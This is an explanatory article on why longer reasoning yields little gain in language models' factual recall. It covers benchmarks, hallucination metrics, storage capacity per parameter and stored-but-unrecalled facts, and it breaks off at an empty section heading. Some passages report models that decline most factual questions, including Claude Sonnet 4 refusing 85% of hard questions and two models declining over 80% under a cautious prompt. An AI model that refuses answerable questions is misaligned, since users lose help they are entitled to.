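# Why factual recall gains little from longer reasoning in language models

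## What factual recall is, and how accuracy and thinking length are measured

Factual recall is a language model's ability to answer a factual question using only what it learned in training, without looking anything up. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do this regularly, and they often get it wrong. Many of the models behind them can also "think", meaning they generate working text before the answer. Longer thinking has brought large gains in mathematics and programming. On factual questions, a little thinking often helps but a lot more adds little, because of how models store and retrieve facts.

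A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are about the size of short words or pieces of longer ones. It performs a long series of arithmetic operations on the text so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token, then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. These operations are determined by the model's weights, also called parameters, which number in the billions in a large model. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next token of an enormous body of text well, and they normally stay fixed afterward. What a model can state about the world without looking it up comes from its weights, so researchers call this parametric knowledge.

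A reasoning model is a language model that has had further training to generate a long chain of thought before its final answer. Each token in that chain requires another pass through the model's weights, so the number of thinking tokens is a fair measure of inference compute, the computation used for answering rather than training. Thinking gives the model more text to work from but doesn't change its weights.

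### A sum and a prize-winner

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple mathematics problem in which a parking lot holds three cars, two more arrive, and the model must say how many are there. The question contains everything needed for the answer except the rules of arithmetic. A model can write out the step 3 + 2 = 5 and, if it makes a mistake, return to the question and count again. Harder problems need more steps, but each step still follows from the question or the steps already written.

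*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) includes the question "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" The answer is Michio Sugeno. The question is closed-book, meaning the model gets no documents, search or other tools. A model might reason that Rosenblatt was a pioneer of neural networks and that the winner probably worked on something similar, but it can't deduce which of the dozens of remaining researchers won. It also can't check a name it comes up with, because its only source is the same set of weights that supplied the name.

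Many questions require both recall and derivation. To find the age gap between the painter George Frederic Watts and his first wife, Ellen Terry, a model has to recall their birth dates, but it can derive the difference by subtraction. A model may also fail to produce a fact on request even when the fact is stored in its weights, as *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) documents.

### Setting how long a model thinks

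The crudest way to control thinking length is to turn thinking on or off. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) does this with hybrid models, which can be instructed to produce a thinking text or skip it. The weights are the same in both modes, so stored knowledge can't explain a difference in the answers. The difference comes either from the thinking or from the model having had more training in one mode than in the other.

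Most commercial models offer several levels of reasoning effort. OpenAI's documentation lists none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh and max, though the available settings vary by model. According to Anthropic's *adaptive thinking* page, Claude skips thinking on simple tasks at low effort, almost always thinks at high effort (the default), and thinks with no limit on depth at max. An effort level therefore influences how much a model thinks but doesn't fix the length. A short factual question may well look simple enough for the model to skip thinking.

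Some models accept a numerical budget for thinking tokens. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, a study of 14 reasoning models, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 models budgets of 256 to 2,048 tokens and Claude Sonnet 4 budgets of 1,024 to 4,096. Here too, the setting differs from the number of tokens used. On one set of factual questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash with a budget of 256 used about 192 thinking tokens per question, while GPT-5 at "low" effort used about 477. Because these settings are not comparable across models, careful studies plot accuracy against the average number of thinking tokens each model generated.

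Budget forcing controls thinking length in models that have no built-in setting for it. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *s1*. To shorten thinking, the experimenter inserts the marker that ends it, which forces the model to answer. To lengthen thinking, the experimenter suppresses that marker whenever the model generates it and adds the word "Wait" instead. In their example, a model counts two r's in "raspberry" and begins to end its thinking. After "Wait" is added, it rereads the question, counts again and gets three. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the method raised their model's accuracy from 50% to 57%, with gains levelling off after six suppressions.

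Thinking longer helps in the raspberry example because the model can recount the letters, but it has no text to reread for the Rosenblatt award. It is also uncertain how well budget forcing works, even on reasoning tasks. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that accuracy after "Wait" may rise, fall or stay the same, and that on most problems the models just repeat their earlier answers. *Budget Internalization* (2026) describes a small model, trained to reason within about 4,000 tokens, that spent more tokens after "Wait" without regaining the usual benefit of extra thinking. Zhao and colleagues used budget forcing, with up to twelve extensions, on five small models with public weights, out of the 14 they tested. If accuracy stays flat in those five, this crude way of prolonging thinking could be the reason. Flat accuracy is better evidence about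 recall when the model was trained to use different effort levels.

### Several answers instead of one long one

A model can also use inference compute to generate several answers to the same question in parallel. It picks each token partly at random, so the chains of thought and the answers can differ. Wang and colleagues took a majority vote over such samples, a method they called self-consistency. With 40 samples per question, the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a Google model of the time, rose from 56.5% to 74.4% on a set of grade-school math word problems. They attribute the gain to correct chains of thought reaching the same answer even when their steps differ, while mistakes lead to different answers. When a fact is missing from the weights, reasoning can't bring the samples to the right answer in this way, and if the model is more likely to produce one wrong name than any other, the vote will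 select that name.

A related measure, pass@k, drops the vote. It is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The standard way to estimate it, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), is to draw a larger number of samples s, count the r correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(s − r, k) / C(s, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the probability that k samples taken from the pool are all wrong. If 5 of 100 samples are correct, pass@1 is 5% and pass@10 is about 42%. Researchers then average over all questions.

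That jump helps show what a model can produce at all, which is why Gekhman and colleagues used pass@k, with k up to 100, for closed-book questions. It doesn't show what a user gets, because picking the one right name out of ten requires the answer key, and the nine wrong names aren't penalized.

### Four sets of questions

Most of the measurements on longer thinking and recall come from four benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with reference answers.

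SimpleQA, a benchmark by Wei and colleagues at OpenAI, has 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer that two people agreed on independently. One question is about the Rosenblatt award, and another is about which U.S. station first aired the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect* (KVOS-TV).

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reduced SimpleQA to 1,000 questions, removing near-duplicates, correcting reference answers and balancing the topics. The original set had 119 questions on when Colombian municipalities were founded. One of the remaining questions is where David Hibbett earned his Bachelor of Arts degree (the University of Massachusetts Amherst).

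FACTS Parametric, part of the benchmark suite in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), has 2,104 questions that reflect what many users want to know. The answers appear in Wikipedia, so they were very probably in a model's training data. Many of the questions read like search queries, such as "kevin abstract hometown" (Corpus Christi, Texas).

*Fact, Fetch, and Reason* (Krishna et al., 2024) introduces FRAMES, a set of 824 questions that each draw on two to fifteen Wikipedia articles. It was designed for systems that search, but researchers also run it closed-book, so that the model must answer from memory. A model answering "What Pink Floyd album came out the year Pablo Picasso died?" must first recall that Picasso died in 1973, and then that *The Dark Side of the Moon* came out that year.

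These question sets are deliberately hard. SimpleQA includes a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models got it wrong, and Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that all five of their test models missed. A score of 50% therefore does not mean that a model is wrong about half of what people ordinarily ask. The scores do isolate memory, since models with search do almost perfectly on SimpleQA Verified, as Haas and colleagues note. FRAMES is an exception because a good part of its difficulty lies in combining facts. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, got 41% of it right from memory and only 73% when Krishna and colleagues gave it every article it needed. When thinking raises a FRAMES score, the gain may therefore come mostly from better reasoning rather than better recall.

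### Correct, wrong, abstained

A closed-book answer is graded as correct, wrong or an abstention. Wei and colleagues use the example of a question asking which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct. "Virgil van Dijk" is wrong, and so is an answer that gives both names and apologizes for being unsure. "I don't know" is an abstention. Another language model grades the answers, and it does so accurately. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with two, and Zhao and colleagues got the same result in their own check.

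The number of correct answers is c, the number of wrong answers is i, and the number of abstentions is n. For example, a model that gets 30 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 50 has c = 30, i = 20 and n = 50.

- Accuracy is the correct share of all questions, c/(c + i + n), here 30%.
- The hallucination ratio is the wrong share of all questions, i/(c + i + n), here 20%. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as true; in this setting, it is a wrong answer where the model could have abstained.
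- The hallucination rate, as Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define it, leaves out the questions the model got right: i/(i + n), here 20 out of 70, or 29%. (Their grader also allows "partially correct", which counts in the denominator.) It gives the share of wrong answers among the questions where the model had no right answer to give.
- The F-score is the harmonic mean of accuracy and the correct share of attempted answers, which here is 30 out of 50, or 60%. It simplifies to 2c/(2c + 2i + n), so 60/150, or 40%.

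Now let the same model become bolder, and then more cautious, with no change in what it has stored.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Hallucination ratio | Hallucination rate | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 30 | 20 | 50 | 30% | 20% | 29% | 40% |
| Bolder: 30 more guesses, 3 of them lucky | 33 | 47 | 20 | 33% | 47% | 70% | 37% |
| More cautious: 10 wrong answers become abstentions | 30 | 10 | 60 | 30% | 10% | 14% | 43% |

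The bolder version has the highest accuracy of the three, although it has more than doubled its false statements. The cautious version has halved its false statements with no change in accuracy. An abstention and a wrong answer both score zero, so guessing instead of abstaining can raise a model's accuracy but can't lower it.

OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 rank differently on FACTS Parametric depending on whether declined questions count. Cheng and colleagues measured an accuracy of 57.0% for o3 and 55.7% for GPT-5 across all questions. o3 declined 1.9% of the questions and GPT-5 declined 13.3%. Of the questions they attempted, o3 got 58.2% right and GPT-5 got 64.3%.

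The F-score takes wrong answers into account, but two models with very different error rates can still get nearly the same score. On SimpleQA Verified, Claude Opus 4 scored 28.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 28.2. The figures that Haas and colleagues give imply that Opus 4 was wrong on about 16% of the questions and Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 69%. The F-score also rewards some guessing. Wei and colleagues point out that a guess always raises the expected F-score if it is more than 50% likely to be right. The actual threshold is half the model's current F-score, so a model at 40% gains from any guess that is more than 20% likely to be right. They suggest fixing a penalty for wrong answers instead. Jackson and colleagues do this in their main index, which subtracts one point for each wrong answer and would give the three versions in the table 10, −14 and 20.

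Zhao and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy, hallucinations and abstentions together. Their own experiments support this, because even the wording of the prompt changes how often models answer. Their standard prompt told models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". With that prompt, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined more than 80% of the questions, so both needed a different one. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, gave wrong answers to 30% of SimpleQA questions under the standard prompt and to more than 90% when the prompt no longer invited it to abstain.

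## How training stores facts, and what limits how many a model holds

Language models pick up facts as a by-product of learning to predict text. Suppose the training data contain the sentence "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996", a made-up example from *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024). After "born on", the training procedure compares the model's predictions with the actual next token, "October", and adjusts each weight slightly to make "October" more likely. One adjustment has little effect, and updates from millions of other sentences change the same weights and can undo it. If the birthday appears repeatedly, the adjustments add up until the model produces the right date.

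A model consists of a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on one token position at a time. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the feed-forward part computes

V σ(W x),

where x is the list of numbers that represents the text so far at that position, W and V are matrices of weights, and σ is a function that suppresses negative values. Researchers describe this as a key-value memory. Each row of W acts as a key, and multiplying it by x measures how well the two match. Each column of V is a value, which the layer adds to its output in proportion to the match. If x represents a birthday question about Forger, the matching keys bring in values that make "October" more likely. Bojie Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a different person from Allen-Zhu's co-author, cites several studies in support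 of this picture. Among them are Dai and colleagues (2022), who traced individual facts to particular neurons, and Meng and colleagues (2022), who located facts in the weights and edited them.

Both feed-forward and attention layers can store facts. Allen-Zhu and Li removed all the feed-forward layers from their models and found no loss of capacity when each fact had appeared 1,000 times in training. With 100 appearances, removing these layers reduced capacity by more than a third.

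### How many bits a parameter holds

Researchers usually measure stored knowledge in bits. A fact that picks out one of n equally likely possibilities carries log₂ n bits, so a founding year that is equally likely to be any of 500 years carries about 9 bits.

To count the bits in a model, Allen-Zhu and Li invented between 10,000 and 10 million people and gave each a random gender, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. A birth date drawn from 67,200 possibilities carries 16 bits, and one person's attributes together carry 47.6. They turned the attributes into English sentences and trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters on them from scratch. The number of bits stored per parameter is then

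R = [N log₂(N₀ / e^p₁) + N log₂(S₀ / e^p₂)] / P,

where N is the number of people, N₀ the 160 million possible names, S₀ the number of possible combinations of attributes, and P the number of parameters. The terms p₁ and p₂ measure how uncertain the model still is about names and attributes. A model that gives every attribute with certainty has p₂ = 0, while p₁ cannot fall below ln N, because the model has N names to choose from. Perfect storage of 10 million people therefore takes 4 bits each for the names and 47.6 for the attributes, or 516 million bits in all.

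When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter regardless of their depth or width, and none exceeded 2.3. With 100 appearances, they stored about 1. Compressing the trained weights from 16 bits each to 8 made almost no difference, but compressing them to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter by another method. They trained models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on strings of 64 random tokens, which contain no pattern to learn. The models memorized small collections completely. Once a collection exceeded a model's capacity, adding more strings did not increase the total amount memorized. A model with 6.9 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 strings.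 *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a much lower figure, about 0.8 bits per parameter, for another family of small transformers memorizing random labels.

In all three experiments, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, but the capacity per parameter depends on the architecture, the data and the amount of repetition. None of the experiments measured capacity in a model above 500 million parameters, so applying these figures to commercial models is an extrapolation.

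At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters has room for 2 billion bits. If it stored nothing but founding years at 9 bits each, it could hold

2,000,000,000 / 9 ≈ 220 million facts.

At 3.6 bits per parameter the answer is 400 million, and at 1 bit it is 110 million. A real model holds far fewer. This calculation leaves out the bits needed to record which institution each year belongs to, and it leaves no room for grammar, programming or reasoning, which use the same weights. It also assumes that the training data consists entirely of useful, often-repeated facts. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with seven times as much junk text, capacity fell by a factor of 20 for facts seen 100 times, but by a factor of only 1.3 for facts seen 1,000 times. Starting each useful passage with a special token, much like a website's name, reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one.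 On the other hand, a model that has learned that some centuries produced more universities than others needs slightly fewer than 9 bits per year.

At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. Yet models of about that size miss nearly all questions about obscure facts, including many whose answers are in Wikipedia.

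### Larger models hold rarer facts

Li measured this with 1,400 closed-book questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of obscurity. GPT-5 wrote most of the easy questions. It was little use for hard ones because about 82% of its questions fell in the two easiest tiers, even when the prompt asked for harder ones. The hard questions come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and from publication records of computer science researchers. Tier 1 includes the capital of Norway, tier 2 the composer of the *Enigma Variations*, tier 5 the year Eliot, Maine, was founded (1810), and tier 7 the country where Tadekho Hill lies (Canada).

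Six models of increasing capability define the tiers. For example, a question belongs in tier 3 if Qwen 3 32B answers it correctly and the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B does not. Tier 7 contains the questions that all six miss. Li discarded the roughly 15% of candidate questions that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong, and later removed 89 ambiguous or faulty questions, leaving 1,311. A model's score is its average accuracy over the seven tiers. Wrong answers and refusals count as zero.

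Li tested 201 models and fitted a line to 93 with public weights and known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

accuracy (%) = 24.2 + 15.9 × log₁₀(parameters in billions).

Each tenfold increase in parameters thus adds about 15.9 percentage points. The line puts a 10-billion-parameter model at about 40% and a 100-billion-parameter model at about 56%. R-squared, the share of the variation in scores that size accounts for, is 0.91. Li's results for four models from Meta show where the gains fall:

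| Model | Parameters | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 | Tier 6 | Tier 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | 87% | 60% | 13% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 97% | 96% | 51% | 26% | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71 billion | 99% | 99% | 81% | 57% | 22% | 5% | 2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 402 billion | 99% | 99% | 90% | 80% | 51% | 21% | 9% |

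Even the smallest model stores most of the common facts, so larger models gain mainly on rarer ones. A few facts appear in millions of web documents, while a great many, called long-tail facts, appear in only a handful. Storing the capital of Norway improves a model's predictions every time the subject comes up, but the founding year of Eliot comes up so seldom that other updates can overwrite it before it appears again.

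A model can store only a small fraction of the information in its training text. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it has about one bit of storage for every 520 tokens. When they trained small models on ordinary text, the models memorized individual passages until their capacity ran out, then shifted toward learning patterns that many passages share. A larger model can store more of the details.

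A particular fact about a famous subject can still be rare. For entities with articles in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, Li found that models got names right 73% of the time but founding or opening years only 47% of the time. Few of the many texts that name a well-known bridge say when it opened. The founding years of towns were even harder than the towns' prominence would predict, which helps explain why SimpleQA's many questions about Colombian municipalities were difficult.

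### How reliable the scaling result is

Li, the chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, is the study's only author, and the first version had serious faults. It subtracted points for wrong answers, but its code reset negative tier scores to zero, although the text said otherwise. Two researchers who post as Sturb and LawrenceC reran the analysis in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026) and also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems cut the estimated size of GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion. Li replied that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, and conceded that the work was premature.

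The revised version drops the penalty and gives ranges instead of single sizes, but it still has some errors. For example, the text gives a prediction of about 490 billion parameters for Nemotron-70B, while the full results list 86 billion. The ranges are also wide, extending about threefold in either direction, so GPT-5.5 could have anywhere from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters. This makes the test a poor way to estimate the size of a model when that size is undisclosed. It matters less for whether larger models hold more facts, because the evidence for that comes from models of known size.

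Refusing to answer lowers a model's score whether or not it has stored the facts. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51%, while its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 73%. Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the tier 5 questions, compared with 15% for the older model. It may have stored just as many of the facts, so a cautious model's score is best read as a minimum estimate of what it has stored.

Part of the result also follows from how the tiers are defined. Five of the models that define them range from 0.5 billion to 1 trillion parameters. By construction, the smallest answers tier 1 and the largest answers tiers 1 to 5, a gain of four tiers out of seven, or 57 points, over a 2,000-fold increase in size. That is about 17 points per tenfold increase, close to the 15.9 that Li measured. The exact slope therefore depends as much on the choice of questions as on the models.

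However, the other 88 models fall near the same line, though the design does not force them to. Similarly, on SimpleQA, which has no such tiers, size accounts for 90% of the variation in scores among the ten open models for which Li found published results. Li also cites Kandpal and colleagues (2023), who found a nearly perfect fit between accuracy on rare facts and the logarithm of model size within a single family of models. The evidence that larger models hold more rare facts is strong, though no single slope applies to every set of questions.

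### Newer models of the same size

Developers have been getting more reasoning skill out of the same number of parameters. Li set out to test the "densing law", the claim that the model size needed for a given level of capability halves about every 3.5 months. If factual recall followed this trend, accuracy at a fixed size would rise by about 1.3 percentage points a month.

Li took 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and modeled accuracy as a function of size and release date. At a fixed size, accuracy rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.04 to +0.33 points, so the trend is indistinguishable from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that demand much more reasoning, the same kind of calculation gives a gain of about 2 points a month.

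Slow progress remains possible, since the top of the interval is about 4 points a year, as much as a model would gain from being 1.9 times larger. The data do rule out the densing law's prediction of a yearly gain equivalent to an elevenfold increase in size. Leaving out the six smallest models raises the estimate to 0.20 points a month, which is close to statistical significance (p = 0.06).

Refusals could hide an improvement if newer models hold more facts but decline more questions. This is somewhat less likely because the first version of the study also showed no upward trend, even though its penalty for wrong answers favored models that refuse. Sturb and LawrenceC confirmed that result under several other specifications, including one that allowed for differences between developers.

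The contrast makes sense because a model can use one method of subtraction for any pair of numbers, and better training can make that method more compact or more reliable. Knowing when Eliot was founded doesn't help a model work out when another town was founded, so the model needs separate bits to store each year.

Jackson and colleagues also find that general ability poorly predicts performance on factual questions. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b scored well on a general index of AI capability but poorly on the paper's factual index, where the older Llama 3.1 405B did well. These results are weaker evidence about how much a model stores, because the factual index rewards declining to answer, and the paper classes Llama 3.1 405B among the models with less knowledge and more caution.

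### Total and active parameters

Many large models are mixtures of experts. Their feed-forward layers contain many parallel blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token through only a few of them. A model's total parameters include every expert, while its active parameters are only those that process a given token. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has 397 billion total parameters and 17 billion active ones. It scored 65% on Li's questions, while Qwen3.5-27B, which uses all 27 billion of its parameters for every token, scored 52%.

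The larger model does better because its facts are spread across all of its experts. An expert that isn't used for one token may hold a fact the model needs for another. Across 41 mixture-of-experts models, total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in Li's scores and active parameters for 41%.

Part of that gap is a statistical artifact. Sturb and LawrenceC point out that most of the models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and such a narrow range lowers R-squared by itself. When they used each measure to predict the size of a model left out of the fit, the typical error was 1.69-fold with active parameters and 1.49-fold with total parameters.

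A controlled experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li gives better evidence. They trained models with 32 experts that used only 8.8% of their parameters for each token. Ordinary models with the same total number of parameters had only 1.3 times the capacity. If only active parameters mattered, they would have had about 11 times the capacity. Developers can therefore add storage without a matching increase in computation per token.

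### What "fixed at training time" means

A model's knowledge is fixed at training time because its weights don't change during use. It therefore has the same stored facts to draw on after 100,000 thinking tokens as after ten. The number of facts it recalls can vary, but in Li's tests turning thinking on raised accuracy by only about 2 points on average, and OpenAI's "Pro" versions mostly scored about 1 point above the standard ones.

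A model's parameter count limits how much it can store, while the training data and the amount of repetition determine what it does store. Allen-Zhu and Li's figures are 1 bit per parameter when a model has seen each fact 100 times and 2 bits at capacity, so a model with 100 exposures per fact may still have room for about as much again.

Developers can also add recent events to a finished model by training it on new text, and correct single facts by editing its weights. But Li cites Chen and colleagues (2025), who found that models retain fewer facts after successive rounds of fine-tuning (further training on narrower material). Each change produces a new set of weights, which a company may release under the old product name. Search results and uploaded documents supply facts in the text the model reads, without changing its weights.

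## Facts that are stored but cannot be recalled at once

A wrong answer to a factual question can have two causes. Suppose someone asks a model "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" and it names a band other than Oasis. The weights may not store that fact, in which case the model needs more training or more parameters. Or the weights may store it, but the model fails to recall it from this question and might answer correctly if asked where Oasis played their first gig. An accuracy score counts both cases as the same error.

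In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Nitay Calderon and colleagues at Google Research and the Technion designed a test that can distinguish facts a model never stored (the "empty shelves") from facts it stored but can't recall (the "lost keys"). They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions about each fact, and graded more than 4 million responses.

### Testing storage and recall separately

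The researchers built this benchmark, called WikiProfile, from a sample of 10,000 Wikipedia pages. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro look in the opening paragraphs for facts that a reader couldn't guess from the preceding text, and write questions about them. If a check with Google Search suggested that any question about a fact had several possible answers, the fact was discarded with all its questions. The researchers then read the 237 facts on which four leading models had all failed at least one question, and removed 43 as faulty.

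One of the facts concerns Love and Money, a Scottish band that three former members of Friends Again formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson. Its ten questions divide as follows:

- Two questions test encoding, meaning whether the model has stored the fact. In one, the model reads the Wikipedia text up to the point where Paterson's name appears and has to continue the sentence. In the other, it reads the same text and then a question asking for the bassist's name.
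- Four questions test recall, without the Wikipedia text. Two direct questions give the band and ask for the bassist, and two reverse questions give the bassist and ask for the band. Each pair has one question that stays close to Wikipedia's wording and one in everyday language, such as "Which band was formed by Bobby Paterson with three guys from Friends Again?"
- Four questions are multiple-choice versions of the recall questions.

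The encoding questions recreate the conditions under which the model probably learned the fact. Thinking is always turned off for these questions, because otherwise the model might work out the answer from other facts.

Each model answered every question eight times. If c of the answers are correct and i are wrong, the score for the question is

g = c / (c + i).

A model *encodes* a fact if g is above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding questions. It *knows* the fact if g is above 0.5 on all four recall questions. The researchers tested for knowledge twice, with thinking off and with thinking on, which gives five possible profiles:

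| Profile | Encoded? | Known without thinking? | Known with thinking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |

"Inference without encoding" covers facts that a model derives from other facts or guesses correctly, and stored facts that the encoding questions failed to detect. In fewer than 0.5% of cases, a model answered questions about a fact correctly without thinking but failed both encoding questions, so the researchers excluded these cases.

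The encoding test is much easier to pass than the knowledge test. A fact counts as encoded after one success out of two, with plenty of hints from the Wikipedia text, but it counts as known only after four successes out of four without those hints. The researchers chose these rules because reproducing a fact in any setting is evidence that the model has stored it, whereas a model that reliably knows a fact should still recall it when the wording or direction of the question changes. But the rules also widen the gap between what a model "encodes" and what it "knows". Without thinking, GPT-5 knew 62% of the facts, yet it answered both direct questions correctly for 83% of the facts it encoded and both reverse questions for 74%. A user who asks a single question will therefore get a right answer more often than the 62% suggests.

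### How much the models store and recall

The table gives results for seven of the 13 models, as percentages of all facts. The last column, calculated from the published figures, is the share of encoded but not directly recalled facts that the model recalls with thinking.

| Model | Encoded | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure | Recovered by thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
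| Gemini 3 Pro | 98% | 72% | 15% | 11% | 2% | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 62% | 22% | 12% | 4% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92% | 57% | 18% | 18% | 7% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini | 83% | 44% | 20% | 19% | 14% | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96% | 66% | 10% | 20% | 4% | 34% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76% | 36% | 9% | 32% | 23% | 21% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14% | 1% | under 1% | 13% | 85% | 4% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 have stored nearly all of these facts, but they can't directly recall 26% and 34% of them, respectively. Even with thinking, they fail to recall 11% and 12%. Most of the facts they still get wrong with thinking are therefore ones they have stored (87% for Gemini 3 Pro).

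Across the Gemini and GPT-5 models, thinking recovers 40–65% of the facts that a model encodes but can't directly recall, and less than 20% of the facts it doesn't encode. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model reach facts it has stored. This comparison rests on few cases for the strongest models, since Gemini 3 Pro failed to encode only about 40 facts and GPT-5 about 100. GPT-5 mini gives a better test, with more than 350 unencoded facts. Thinking recovered 19% of those, compared with 52% of the encoded facts the model couldn't directly recall.

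GPT-4.1 and the Gemma 3 models have no built-in thinking mode, so "thinking on" meant prompting them to think step by step. They recovered a smaller share, and the three larger Gemma models more often gave both right and wrong answers to the same question. Training a model to think may therefore matter more than having it write more text. The researchers caution that these models also differ from the others in size, training data and much else.

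From the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model to the 27-billion-parameter one, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23% of facts, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. Recall failures became more common mainly because the largest model had five times as many stored facts to recall. The share of encoded facts that the models recalled directly rose with size, from about 6% for the 1B model to 24% for the 4B, 37% for the 12B and 47% for the 27B. These figures allow a more favorable reading than the researchers' conclusion that larger models store more facts but don't necessarily get better at recalling them.

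Some details of the method could affect these numbers, though probably not by much. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions, graded the answers and was one of the 13 models tested. However, when GPT-5 regraded 4,160 answers, the two graders agreed on 98.2% of them. The "known" totals slightly overstate how well models do with thinking on, because they include some facts that a model gets right without thinking but wrong with it. Raising the passing score from 0.5 to 0.99 changed the percentages but not the main results.

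### Rare facts and reversed questions

Recall failures are concentrated in facts from little-read Wikipedia pages and in reverse questions. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of their pages and 99.5% from the most-viewed fifth, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63% from the least-viewed pages and 85% from the most-viewed, a gap of 21 points. The gap was wider for recall than for encoding in ten of the 13 models. The exceptions were the three smallest Gemma models, which often hadn't stored the rare facts.

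The researchers propose that recall depends on how closely a question resembles the text in which the model learned the fact. A famous fact turns up in news stories, biographies and quizzes, so training connects it with many kinds of text, and almost any question about it resembles one of them. A rare fact may appear in only a few similar sentences. The model can complete those sentences, but a bare question contains less of the text that surrounded the fact in training. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers had no access to the training data and used page views to estimate how often a fact appears there.

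Rephrasing a question doesn't seem to hurt recall. The researchers ran 104 statistical tests comparing questions close to Wikipedia's wording with questions in everyday language, and found no significant differences after correcting for the number of tests. Recall does suffer when the surrounding text is missing or the question runs in the opposite direction.

The order in which a text states a fact affects recall because models learn by predicting what comes next. The sentence "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk" trains a model to produce "Boardwalk" after text about Oasis, but not "Oasis" after text about the Boardwalk. Researchers call the resulting weakness the reversal curse, a term from a 2024 paper by Berglund and colleagues. It affects popular facts less if other texts in the training data state them the other way round.

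Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. When the questions were multiple-choice, nine models did better on the reverse questions and the other four did about equally well on both. The researchers conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions and only have trouble producing the answer. But the models may have relied on the direction they learned. A multiple-choice question about Bobby Paterson's band lists "Love and Money" as an option, so a model can start from the band and check whether Paterson fits. The result is therefore good evidence that the fact is stored, but weaker evidence that it is stored in both directions.

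Thinking adds the most points where direct recall is weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20 points for the least-viewed pages and 11 for the most-viewed, which narrowed the gap from 21 points to 12.5. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which narrowed the gap from 9 points to 2. The researchers compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue, which one can recall by thinking of related things.

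The gains are larger partly because there was more to recover. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 37% of its encoded facts from the least-viewed pages, and thinking recovered a little over half of those. It failed to recall only 15% from the most-viewed pages, and thinking recovered nearly three quarters. Thinking therefore adds more percentage points for rare facts, but each forgotten rare fact is less likely to be recovered. For GPT-5, thinking recovered about 70% of the failures on direct questions and 73% on reversed ones, so reversing the question didn't make forgotten facts harder to recover.

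### Thinking off and on in other tests

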